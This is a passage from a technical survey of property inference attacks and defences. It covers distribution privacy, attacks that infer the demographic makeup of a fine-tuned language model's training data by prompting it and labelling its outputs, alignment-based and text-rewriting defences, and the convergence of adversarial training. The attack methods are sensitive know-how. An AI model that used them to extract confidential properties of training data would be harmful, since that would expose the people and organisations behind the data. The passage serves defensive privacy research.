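The attacker also didn't adapt to the defences, and trained its shadow models on unprocessed data. Stock and colleagues expect that an attacker who processed its own data in the same way would do better, while the provider's model would lose just as much accuracy. They are probably right, because most of these methods leave the property in place. Noise doesn't undo the darkening of an image, and the program that generated the synthetic census records is designed to imitate the original data, with no step to change the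 sex ratio. If the property is still in the training data, attack success probably fell because of the same mismatch that made private training look more effective than it was.

Deleting the sensitive column removes some information about the property, but Suri and Evans point out that correlated columns still reveal it. In the census data, for example, another column has the values "husband" and "wife", which indicate a person's sex.

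### Guarantees for facts about a whole data set

The evidence so far comes from experiments with particular attacks, but a smaller line of work starts from a definition of privacy that covers every attack. In *Attribute Privacy*, Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) distinguish a secret property of the records the bank holds from a secret parameter of the population those records came from. They give a mechanism based on Gaussian noise for data that follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution.

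Chen and Ohrimenko (2022), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, use a more general definition that needs fewer assumptions. The provider lists the pairs of populations that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as clients with a default rate of 10% and clients with a rate of 20%. A release procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-distribution privacy if, for every listed pair $(\theta_i, \theta_j)$ and every set $S$ of results,

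$$\Pr[M(D) \in S \mid \theta_i] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D) \in S \mid \theta_j] + \delta,$$

where $D$ is a random data set from the population in question. Differential privacy has the same form but compares data sets that differ in one record.

The definition translates directly into the attacker's advantage. With $\delta = 0$ and the pair listed in both orders, no attacker can exceed

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

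For $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker's advantage is at most 0.46, a success rate of at most 73%. To keep the advantage below 0.10, the limit suggested in the test protocol, the bank needs $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The bound on the advantage holds even for attackers who know the defence, a guarantee that experiments with adversarial training cannot provide.

The drawback is that the noise can make published statistics inaccurate. Suppose the bank wants to publish its clients' average balance, which would be €1,400 at one default rate and €1,300 at the other. Chen and Ohrimenko's basic mechanism adds Laplace noise whose scale is the gap between the two expected values divided by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the scale is €500, so the published figure would be off by €500 on average. Including more clients doesn't reduce the noise, because the gap between the two expected values stays the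 same.

The mechanism also assumes that the statistic's distribution differs between the two default rates only by a shift. Without that assumption, the noise has to match the farthest that any probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A few extreme values can make this distance very large. In one of Chen and Ohrimenko's examples it is 97, but it falls to 1 if the provider ignores a tenth of the probability, which then counts towards $\delta$.

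Two refinements reduce the noise the bank must add. If a change in the default rate always moves the published statistics in the same direction, the bank needs noise only in that direction. If the statistics vary a lot from sample to sample, this natural variation can replace some of the added noise.

Chen and Ohrimenko tested their mechanisms by publishing five statistics about groups of 100 people from the Adult data, including average age and the number of women, while hiding whether 45% or 55% had high incomes. Without noise, an attack was right 75% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it was right about half the time. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the combined error in the five statistics was 35 with the basic Gaussian mechanism and 13 with both refinements, compared with 1,540 for differential privacy extended to the whole group. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the error with both refinements was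 70, which is large for statistics such as a count out of 100 people.

The mechanism is much harder to apply to a neural network than to five statistics. The bank's telemarketing network has 512 weights between its two hidden layers alone. To calibrate the noise, the bank would have to know how the joint distribution of all the network's parameters changes with the default rate, and nobody has a formula for that. If the bank cares most about the guarantee, it could apply the mechanism to summary statistics and build a model from those, since further processing can't weaken the guarantee. But a model built from a few noisy averages may not be worth selling.

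### Language models fine-tuned on private text

Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose language model, which means training it further on their own documents. Huang, Yadav and colleagues showed in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) that such a model can reveal what proportion of those documents have a given property, and they described two attacks.

The first attack needs no shadow models. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model on conversations between patients and doctors. The attacker sends the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" hundreds of times and lets it continue. Another language model labels each continuation as coming from a female patient, a male patient or neither. The attacker uses the share of women among the labelled texts as an estimate of their share in the training data.

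The second attack uses shadow models in the usual way. For its model information, it counts how often certain words, such as "his" and "female", occur in the text each model generates.

The first attack works well if the provider trains the model on whole conversations, because the model then learns to write the patients' messages as well as the doctors'. If the provider trains it only on the doctors' answers, the attack does no better than a constant guess.

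### Alignment training as a defence

Companies already use alignment training to make finished models more helpful or less offensive. In June 2026, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* adapted it to hide the proportion of a group in the training data. The provider chooses a target share that doesn't depend on the real one, such as 50% women, and trains the finished model until the patients it generates match that target. This method doesn't need the original training data.

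Huang, Yadav and colleagues tried two established algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts written in response to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. If the model writes about women too often, each text about a man is preferred to a text about a woman. The loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\bigg(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\Big]\bigg),$$

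where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives a text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before the defence, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains the model at each step on text it has just generated. Suppose the model writes 500 texts, 70% of them about women, and the target is 50%. Each text about a man earns a reward of 1 and each text about a woman earns 0. The algorithm subtracts the average reward, 0.3, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.46, which gives texts about men a score of +1.53 and texts about women −0.65. It then makes texts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process until the share is close enough to the target.

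The main test used nine target models. Each was a copy of LLaMA-1-7B, an older open model, fine-tuned on 6,500 medical conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved women. The table shows the attacks' average errors for models that learned whole conversations.

| Defence | Error of counting attack | Error of shadow-model attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 0.841 |
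| Under-sampling to 50% women | 13.9 points | 13.4 points | 0.845 |
| Changing the randomness of the output | 9.2 points | 28.9 points | 0.802 |
| DPO | 17.4 points | 6.9 points | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 points | 8.2 points | 0.841 |
| Always guessing 50% | 13.0 points | 13.0 points | |

Both algorithms defeat the counting attack. The shadow-model attack still does much better than a constant guess, and under-sampling protects better against it, with no visible loss of quality.

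However, the quality scores are weak evidence. They measure how closely an answer resembles a real doctor's, and the model scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning, so a defence might erase everything the model had learned from the conversations without lowering the score. A second data set, of medical calculations, is a better test because fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on it raised accuracy from 17% to 37%. DPO and GRPO kept almost all of this gain, while under-sampling lowered accuracy to 35%. But the model leaked little on this data set even without a defence, since the counting attack had an average error of 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for a constant guess. Neither data set has both a serious leak and a task that fine-tuning improves.

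This defence contains a fixed simulated attacker. The provider runs the counting attack on its own model and trains against the result, but it never changes the prompts or the labelling method, and it doesn't train an attack model. The provider also trained on the same prompts that the attacker later used. With four new prompts, the counting attack's average error fell from 17.4 to 11.7 points against DPO and from 13.6 to 7.6 against GRPO. With the prompt "Imagine someone explaining their health concerns to ChatDoctor during a consultation", the error against GRPO was only 4.6 points.

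The word counts suggest that an attacker who knew the defence could do better still. With the new prompts, the correlation between the frequency of "her" and the true share of women was 0.92 both without a defence and after GRPO, and 0.90 after DPO. For "his", DPO changed the correlation from −0.93 to +0.54. An attacker who ran DPO on the shadow models could learn that reversal, but Huang, Yadav and colleagues don't report such a test.

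### Rewriting the text before sharing it

*QuanText*, published in September 2026 by Wang, Lin and Fanti, protects a collection of text that the owner wants to share, such as tweets or medical conversations. It changes both the secret proportion and related features, because attackers can infer the proportion from those features. It doesn't train a model or simulate an attacker. For tweets with a topic, a stance and a sentiment, it works like this.

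1. Use similar public text to estimate how the attributes depend on one another, for instance how stance and sentiment vary with topic.
2. Prepare $\gamma$ candidate distributions for each part of this structure: one set for the topics, and one set for the stances and one for the sentiments within each topic.
3. For each part, find the $k$ candidates closest to the private data and choose one of them at random.
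4. Draw a new combination of attributes for every tweet from the chosen distributions, and match combinations to tweets so that as few attributes as possible change.
5. Have a language model rewrite each tweet to fit its new attributes, reusing relevant phrases from the original.

Wang, Lin and Fanti prove a limit on how much the released text can help an attacker. If the best guess without the text is right with probability $\alpha$, a guess with it is right with probability at most

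$$\alpha \cdot l \cdot \Big(\frac{\gamma}{k}\Big)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of separate choices in step 3 and $l$ measures how strongly writing style depends on content. The limit applies to any attacker, including one who knows the method.

The limit on the chance of a correct guess is much tighter for simple data than for complicated data. With a single attribute, such as the patient's sex, $m = 1$, so $\gamma/k = 2$ at most doubles the chance of a correct guess if style reveals nothing. The tweets have five topics, so $m = 1 + 5 + 5 = 11$ and the factor is $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. If the secret had 10,000 equally likely values, the limit would rise from 0.01% to 20%. With $\gamma/k = 3$ it would exceed 100% and so guarantee nothing.

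The guarantee also applies only to exact guesses, whereas a rival may be satisfied with an estimate of a proportion within a percentage point or two. It assumes that the language model always produces the attributes it was assigned and that the owner knows $l$, which is hard to estimate.

The experiments used 3,000 tweets and sets of 600 medical conversations. The attacker had a language model label each released text and used the resulting proportion as its estimate. When the attacker estimated the share of tweets about abortion, lowering $\gamma/k$ from 12 to 2 raised its average error from about 1 to 10 percentage points and reduced a combined score for the text's usefulness from 0.85 to 0.77. With $\gamma/k$ at 8 or below, QuanText produced larger attack errors and more useful text than two differentially private methods for generating synthetic text. However, the attacker did not use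 the rule that the chosen distribution must be among the closest to the real one.

An owner could fine-tune a model on the rewritten text and share the model instead of the text, but the same limit would apply. How much accuracy the model would lose is unknown, because the usefulness score measures only how closely the rewritten text resembles the original.

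## When do simultaneous gradient steps by provider and attacker converge?

A provider that defends its model by resampling or adding noise still trains in the ordinary way, lowering one loss until it stops falling. In adversarial training, the provider and the simulated attacker push the same objective in opposite directions, so each can undo the other's progress and their updates can cycle indefinitely without converging. If a bank stops training at an arbitrary step, the model it shares is tuned to the attack model as it was at that step.

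The simplest way to train both is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent. If $V$ is the objective $L_T - \gamma L_P$ and $\eta$ is the step size, each round computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi},$$

with both gradients taken at the old values $(\theta_k, \phi_k)$. Training stops moving at a stationary point, where both gradients are zero. The difficulty is that the steps may never get there, even from a starting point very close by.

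### A game with one parameter each

Near a stationary point, a smooth objective is approximately quadratic. A quadratic game with one parameter for each player therefore shows most of what can happen:

$$V(\theta, \phi) = \tfrac12 a\theta^2 + b\theta\phi - \tfrac12 c\phi^2.$$

Here $\theta$ is the distance of the bank's model from the stationary point, and $\phi$ is the attack model's distance from it. If the provider's curvature $a$ is positive, the bank's objective rises when $\theta$ moves away from zero while the attack model stays fixed, so the bank has a reason to move back. The attacker's curvature $c$ plays the same role for $\phi$, and a penalty on large attack parameters increases it. The coupling $b$ measures how strongly a change in one player's parameter alters the other's gradient. It is zero if the attack model does not use this part of the target model.

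The gradients are $a\theta + b\phi$ for the provider and $b\theta - c\phi$ for the attacker. With very small steps, the two parameters move almost continuously, according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix} = -J\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \phi\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ -b & c\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian of the game. Its eigenvalues $\lambda$ determine the motion, because each contributes a component that changes in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. The component shrinks if the real part of $\lambda$ is positive and grows if it is negative. An imaginary part makes the two parameters circle the stationary point. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - (a+c)\lambda + (ac+b^2) = 0$, so

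$$\lambda = \frac{a+c}{2} \pm \sqrt{\Big(\frac{a-c}{2}\Big)^2 - b^2}.$$

Their sum is $a+c$ and their product is $ac+b^2$. Both real parts are positive exactly when

$$a + c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad ac + b^2 > 0.$$

The first condition is that the two curvatures together damp the motion. The second fails only if one curvature is negative and the coupling is too weak to offset it.

### How large can the steps be?

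Real training takes steps of a finite size. One step multiplies each component by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the distance shrinks in the long run only if $|1-\eta\lambda| < 1$ for both eigenvalues. Squaring this gives $1 - 2\eta\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda) + \eta^2|\lambda|^2 < 1$, or

$$\eta < \frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove the same limit for games with any number of parameters, taking the smallest value over all eigenvalues. In the toy game, the eigenvalues are complex when the coupling is strong enough that $2|b| > |a-c|$. Their real part is then $(a+c)/2$ and their squared size is $ac+b^2$, so the limit becomes

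$$\eta < \frac{a+c}{ac+b^2}.$$

The worst case is pure coupling, with $a = c = 0$ and $b = 1$, where $V = \theta\phi$. The attacker gains by giving $\phi$ the same sign as $\theta$, and the bank gains by giving $\theta$ the opposite sign to $\phi$. Starting from $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the first step leads to $(1, 0.1)$ and the second to $(0.99, 0.2)$. The squared distance from the stationary point goes from 1 to 1.01 to 1.0201. Each step is tangent to a circle around the stationary point, so it always ends outside that circle. A smaller step size only slows the spiral. The distance doubles after about 140 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ and about 13,900 with $\eta = 0.01$.

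With a little curvature, the steps converge if the step size $\eta$ is small enough. For $a = c = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, $\eta$ must be below $0.2/1.01$, or about 0.198. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks by 0.5% per step at $\eta = 0.1$ and grows by 1.5% per step at $\eta = 0.3$. A bank whose losses swing more and more widely could therefore first try a smaller step size, although this would not help with pure coupling.

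In *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger attribute the poor convergence of generative adversarial networks to the same two features of the eigenvalues. No step size works if the real part is zero, and only tiny steps work if the imaginary part is large.

A fixed attacker avoids these problems. If $\phi$ stays at some value $\phi_0$, only $\theta$ moves, and with $a > 0$ it converges to $-b\phi_0/a$ for any step size below $2/a$. That helps explain why property unlearning finished so quickly. But this value of $\theta$ is the bank's best reply only to $\phi_0$. If $a$ is negative, the bank doesn't find even that reply, because $\theta$ grows without limit in magnitude, as does the bank's reward for misleading the fixed attack model.

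### Why stronger protection can make training less stable

The leakage weight $\gamma$ multiplies every part of the objective that comes from the attack loss, including the coupling, so doubling $\gamma$ doubles $b$. Raising $\gamma$ can also lower $a$. Attack losses such as squared error usually curve upwards as the guess moves away from the truth, and the bank subtracts this loss, so the leakage term curves the bank's objective downwards.

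Suppose the task loss contributes a curvature of 1 and the leakage term contributes $-0.5\gamma$, so $a = 1 - 0.5\gamma$. Let $b = \gamma$, and let a fixed penalty on the attack model give $c = 0.2$.

| Leakage weight $\gamma$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a + c$ | Largest step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
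| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.3 | none |

With a step size of 0.1, the gradient steps converge at $\gamma = 1.5$ but not at $\gamma = 2$. When $\gamma$ is 2.4 or higher, they don't converge at any step size. A bank that tuned its step size at a low leakage weight and then raised the weight could mistake the resulting oscillation for a limit on how much protection is possible.

The result changes if the attacker's curvature $c$ also comes from the attack loss, because $c$ then grows with $\gamma$. With $c = 0.5\gamma$, for example, $a + c$ stays at 1 and small steps always converge, but the largest step size that converges falls from 0.80 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.12 at $\gamma = 3$. These numbers apply only to the toy game and don't show which values of $\gamma$ are safe for a real network.

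Changing the provider's objective can also help. If the bank aims to leave the attacker undecided, it minimises a term that curves upwards around its minimum, which adds to $a$. This game isn't zero-sum, so the provider and attacker can have different couplings, $b$ and $b'$ respectively, and the second condition becomes $ac + bb' > 0$.

The same form applies when the attacker trains on shadow models, as in D-S²HARE. A change in the target may then move the attack model in a direction that worsens its guess about the target, so $b'$ can have the opposite sign to $b$. With $a = c = 0.5$, $b = 1$ and $b' = -1$, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5. The parameters then drift away without circling, and neither player has an incentive to bring them back.

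### Letting the attacker move faster

Suppose $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$. At equal speeds $a + c = -0.1$, so the game is unstable. Now let the attacker take steps $\tau$ times as large as the provider's. This multiplies the second row of $J$ by $\tau$, and the conditions become

$$a + \tau c > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \tau(ac + b^2) > 0.$$

The first condition requires $\tau > -a/c = 1.25$. The second holds for every $\tau$, because $ac + b^2 = 0.8$ is positive. An attacker moving twice as fast as the provider therefore satisfies both. At $\tau = 2$, the two quantities are 0.3 and 1.6, so the provider's step size must stay below $0.3/1.6 \approx 0.19$.

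When $a$ is negative, the bank gains by moving away from the stationary point as long as the attack model stays fixed. A fast attacker exploits the move before the bank has gone far, so the bank does better by returning.

A much faster attacker is not always better. The last column of this table shows how many steps it takes in the long run to cut the distance to a tenth, using the best step size for each ratio.

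| Attacker's speed ratio $\tau$ | Provider's largest step size | Steps to cut the distance to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | never |
| 2 | 0.19 | 325 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 227 |

Increasing the ratio $\tau$ of the attacker's step size to the provider's damps the circling until $\tau$ reaches about 22. Above that, the circling has stopped, and the provider has to take smaller steps because the attacker's steps, $\tau$ times larger, would otherwise overshoot.

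A very fast attacker can cause another problem that the quadratic game leaves out. Fiez and Ratliff warn that if one player settles too quickly, the slower player's gradients can vanish. The same problem occurred in property unlearning when the attack model was completely certain.

### Which stopping points are worth reaching?

At a local Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by making a small move alone. If $a > 0$ and $c > 0$, the stationary point of the toy game is a strict local Nash equilibrium, and small enough steps converge to it at any speed ratio. With $a = -0.5$, the stationary point is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the bank could gain by moving while the attack model stays fixed.

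The real attacker moves second, so the provider should judge a move by its result after the attacker replies. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) defines a local minimax point for games with this order of moves. At such a point, the attack model is at a local maximum, and no small change by the provider can lower the objective once the attacker has made its best nearby reply.

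In the toy game with $c > 0$, the attacker's best reply to $\theta$ is $\phi = b\theta/c$. Substituting it into $V$ leaves

$$\Phi(\theta) = \max_\phi V(\theta,\phi) = \tfrac12\Big(a + \frac{b^2}{c}\Big)\theta^2,$$

so the point is a strict local minimax point if $c > 0$ and $a + b^2/c > 0$. With $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, the bracket equals 2. The bank would lose by moving, even though its own curvature is negative. Jin and colleagues give the example $-x^2 + 5xy - y^2$, which corresponds to $a = -2$, $b = 5$ and $c = 2$. Here $a + c = 0$, so equal-speed steps spiral outwards from a perfectly good solution, and any ratio above 1 fixes this for small steps.

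Training at equal speeds can also converge to a bad solution. Take $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = -0.5$. Both stability conditions hold, since $a + c = 0.5$ and $ac + b^2 = 0.5$, and the steps converge for any $\eta$ below 1. But $c$ is negative, so the attack model has settled where any small change to it would improve the attack. The bank would see steady training losses and a failing attacker and conclude that its model was safe. With a ratio $\tau$ above 2, $a + \tau c$ becomes negative and training leaves this point.

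Fiez and Ratliff proved that the toy game's behaviour is general. At a stationary point of a zero-sum game with many parameters, let $A$ be the matrix of the provider's second derivatives, $B$ the coupling matrix and $C$ minus the matrix of the attacker's second derivatives. If none of the relevant matrices is degenerate, the point is stable for every ratio above some finite $\tau^*$ if and only if $C$ and

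$$A + BC^{-1}B^{\top}$$

are both positive definite, meaning that they have positive curvature in every direction. These are the conditions for a strict local minimax point. They also proved that a stable point of any other kind becomes unstable once the ratio is high enough. Jin and colleagues had already shown this correspondence, up to degenerate points, for ratios that grow without limit.

These theorems are local. A finite $\tau^*$ exists for each good solution, but computing it requires second derivatives at a solution the bank hasn't found yet. The region from which training converges may be tiny, and Fiez and Ratliff say their result doesn't rule out endless cycles elsewhere.

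The best solution overall may not be a stationary point. Jin and colleagues show this with $V = 0.2\,\theta\phi - \cos\phi$. If $\phi$ is between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the provider's best choice is $\theta = 0$, where the attack models $\phi = \pi$ and $\phi = -\pi$ do equally well. Moving $\theta$ in either direction helps one of them. But gradient training uses one attack model at a time, and against $\phi = \pi$ the provider's gradient is $0.2\pi$, so the next step lowers $\theta$ and makes the model more vulnerable to $\phi = -\pi$. Something similar may have happened when Stock and colleagues adjusted models against 15 attack models in turn.

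Defences with three networks, such as Inf2Guard, need another check. In domain-adversarial training, a method for carrying a classifier over to a new kind of data, one network extracts features, another predicts labels and a third acts as the opponent. In *Domain Adversarial Training* (2022), Acuna, Law and colleagues treat each network as a separate player and give this example of a shared cost:

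$$\tfrac12\big(\omega_1^2 + 4\omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2 - \omega_3^2\big).$$

The first two networks minimise the cost and the third maximises it. At $(0,0,0)$, no network can improve its objective by moving alone. But if the first two move together to $(-1, 1)$, the cost falls from 0 to −1. An encoder and a label predictor that belong to the same provider can move together in this way, so testing each network separately would wrongly show that the point is optimal for the provider.

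### What earlier work proved for image generators

Most convergence results for two-network training come from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. The generator corresponds to the provider and the discriminator to the attacker.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, proved that small simultaneous steps converge to equilibrium at an exponential rate from nearby starting points. They assumed that at equilibrium the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator gives every example even odds of being real. Changing the generator alone then has no effect on the objective, so the generator's curvature is zero. The discriminator's curvature is positive in the standard GAN. In the toy game this means $a = 0$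 and $c > 0$, so $a + c = c$ and $ac + b^2 = b^2$, which are both positive as long as the players are coupled ($b \neq 0$). The Wasserstein GAN has $c = 0$, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that its training can cycle forever.

They also assumed that generators near the solution produce data covering the same range of values as the real data. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed that training can fail to converge without this assumption. In their example, all real data lie at zero, the generator produces a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $\phi$. Near the solution, this is the pure-coupling game, with $b = 1/2$ up to sign for the standard GAN loss. Simultaneous steps move away from the solution at every step size and from every starting point except the solution itself.

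A faster opponent doesn't help when $a = c = 0$, because the sum $a + \tau c$ is then zero for every $\tau$. Mescheder and colleagues found no improvement when they tried different speeds. A speed ratio can only redistribute existing damping between the players.

Neither theorem applies directly to the bank. The counterpart of a perfect generator would be a telemarketing model that hides the default rate completely without losing accuracy. No such model exists in the recession example, and the bank's best compromise leaves the attacker with some information. The bank's task loss may add positive curvature that a GAN generator lacks, but only in parameter directions that affect the model's predictions. Many directions in a large network barely affect them, and these are the natural places to hide the default rate or leave traces of it.

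### How many steps does it take?

Local theorems don't establish how long training takes from an ordinary starting point. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) gives a bound that holds from any starting point, under a strong condition on the attacker. For every target model, the objective must be strongly concave in $\phi$, meaning that it curves downwards by at least some $\mu > 0$ in every direction. The attacker then has a single best reply and no other local maxima to get stuck on. The bound allows the provider's problem to have any number of local minima.

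Let $\ell$ be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance, and let $\kappa = \ell/\mu$. A large $\kappa$ means that the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than the attacker's weakest curvature. Lin and colleagues use the step sizes

$$\eta_\theta = \frac{1}{16(\kappa+1)^2\,\ell}, \qquad \eta_\phi = \frac{1}{\ell}.$$

If the attack parameters stay within a bounded range, the algorithm reaches a model where the gradient of $\Phi(\theta) = \max_\phi V(\theta,\phi)$ is no larger than $\epsilon$ in a number of steps proportional to $\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ by a factor of ten therefore requires 100 times as many steps.

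The theorem's step sizes are very conservative. For the toy game with $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, $\kappa$ is about 3.6 and the attacker's step size would be about 340 times the provider's, although any ratio above 1.25 works near the solution. Lin and colleagues cite a later local analysis in which a ratio proportional to $\kappa$ is both necessary and sufficient. This agrees with the toy game, where the threshold $-a/c$ cannot exceed $\ell/\mu$.

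The guarantee also applies to some model produced during training, not necessarily the last one. The algorithm returns one of these models at random, while practitioners usually take one from the point where the learning curve flattens. The attack model may still be changing substantially when the target model is almost stationary.

A provider can make its attacker strongly concave by using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but the prescribed speed ratio can be impractically large. If the model information has a squared length of 100 and the penalty weight is 0.01, $\kappa$ can be about 2,500, which makes the ratio about 100 million. A stronger penalty lowers $\kappa$ but produces a cruder attacker. The neural networks that Yang and colleagues and Stock and colleagues used as attack models aren't strongly concave.

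Weaker assumptions give weaker bounds. If the attacker's problem is concave but may be flat in some directions, the bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 64. The bound is about the same if the problem is strongly concave but the objective has sharp corners, which ReLU networks can create. Without concavity, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

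In practice, the provider and attacker also estimate gradients from small batches of records, which adds noise. With a constant step size, this noise tends to keep the parameters jittering around a stable point. Fiez and Ratliff prove local convergence with noisy gradients if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, but note that shrinking them too quickly can stall training.

### Changing the steps

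In alternating training, the provider steps first, and the attacker then computes its step using the provider's new parameters. Most of the defences described earlier, including that of Nasr and colleagues, alternate in some form. Mescheder and colleagues show that in the pure-coupling game, alternating steps circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance instead of spiralling outwards, if the steps are small enough. Taking several attacker steps per round only makes the circling faster.

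In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, then return to where they started and use those gradients for the real step. This turns their path inwards, towards the equilibrium, because each player responds to where the other is about to be. A second-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard tool for solving differential equations, uses the average of the gradients at the starting point and the trial point. It follows the continuous motion more closely than ordinary gradient steps do.

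The next table works out all four methods for the toy game with $b = 1$.

| Method | Gradients per player and step | Change in distance per step, $a = c = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ | Largest step size, $a = c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | +0.5% | 0.20 |
| Alternating | 1 | none on average | 1.82 |
| Extragradient | 2 | −0.5% | 1.16 |
| Runge–Kutta | 2 | +0.001% | 1.04 |

Alternating steps offer the best tradeoff in this game, since they can be nine times as large without requiring extra gradients. Of the four methods, only extragradient converges under pure coupling. However, in directions with curvature and no coupling, extragradient converges only for $\eta < 1/a$, while ordinary steps converge for $\eta < 2/a$.

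### Changing the objective

Instead of changing the steps, the provider can add damping. In their one-parameter GAN, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the discriminator's slope with $\tfrac12 c\phi^2$. The eigenvalues become

$$\frac{c}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{c^2}{4} - b^2},$$

so any positive $c$ makes small steps converge, and at $c = 2b$ the circling stops. They prove local convergence for general GANs with a similar penalty, under assumptions like those of Nagarajan and Kolter but without the one about the range of the data. In tests on images from all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, unpenalised training soon produced hardly any variety, while training with the penalty stayed stable.

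Damping the attacker also weakens it. Its best reply in the toy game is $b\theta/c$, which for $b = 1$ shrinks from $10\theta$ at $c = 0.1$ to $0.5\theta$ at $c = 2$. If $a = -0.5$, equal-speed training needs $c$ above 0.5 to stop the spiral and below 2 to keep $ac + b^2$ positive. Above 2, the attacker reacts so weakly that the bank gains by moving away even after the attacker has replied.

Nagarajan and Kolter put the penalty on the other player. They add the squared size of the attacker's gradient to the provider's objective:

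$$V(\theta,\phi) + \mu\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi}\Big)^2.$$

The penalty steers the provider away from models on which the attacker's gradient is large, meaning that the attack model could still improve quickly. It doesn't move the stationary point, because the attacker's gradient is already zero there. In the toy game, the penalty raises the provider's curvature from $a$ to $a + 2\mu b^2$ and leaves the product of the eigenvalues unchanged. With $a = -0.5$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, any $\mu$ above 0.05 stabilises equal-speed training for small steps. With $\mu = 0.25$, the step size limit is 0.5. The simulated attacker keeps its full strength, which is an advantage for a defence, but computing the penalty requires second derivatives.

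### Tests in domain-adversarial training

No published study compares these methods on a property inference defence. The closest evidence comes from experiments by Acuna and colleagues. In their main task, a classifier learns from labelled computer renderings and is then used to recognise objects in unlabelled photographs. Its feature extractor is trained to help a label classifier while preventing a domain classifier from telling renderings from photographs. This objective has the same form as the bank's, with the domain in place of the default rate.

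Acuna and colleagues derive a limit on the step size that nearly equals $2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)/|\lambda|^2$ when the eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a large imaginary part. Their numerical example has eigenvalues with a real part of 3 and an imaginary part of about 99. They print a limit of 0.0062, but their formula gives about 0.0006. If the imaginary part were zero, the same real part would allow a step size of 0.67, so strong coupling cuts the limit by a factor of about 1,000.

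On the photographs, carefully tuned gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reached 71.7% accuracy, and the Runge–Kutta method reached 73.8%. With a more advanced training objective, Runge–Kutta reached 76.4% after 10,500 steps, while gradient descent with momentum reached 72.9% after 29,500. Runge–Kutta also finished sooner, because each of its steps took less than twice as long.

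Extragradient did much worse than the toy game suggests. On a handwritten-digit task, it could not train with step sizes above 0.006 and performed worse than every other method, including plain gradient descent. The stricter limit in directions without coupling explains at most a factor of two, so something else in these networks must also contribute. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter, was the least stable of the standard methods and diverged at step sizes above 0.001. Consensus optimisation, which penalises the gradients of all players, did slightly better than gradient descent but not as well as Runge–Kutta.

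A bank has reason to try Runge–Kutta steps if its training oscillates, since they need no extra settings. But Acuna and colleagues measured how well the classifier recognised objects, and did not train new attackers to test whether the features still revealed the domain. Their domain classifier also had far more training examples than the bank's attack model would, so the coupling and curvature in the bank's game could be quite different.

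## What does the convergence proof for the arms race establish?

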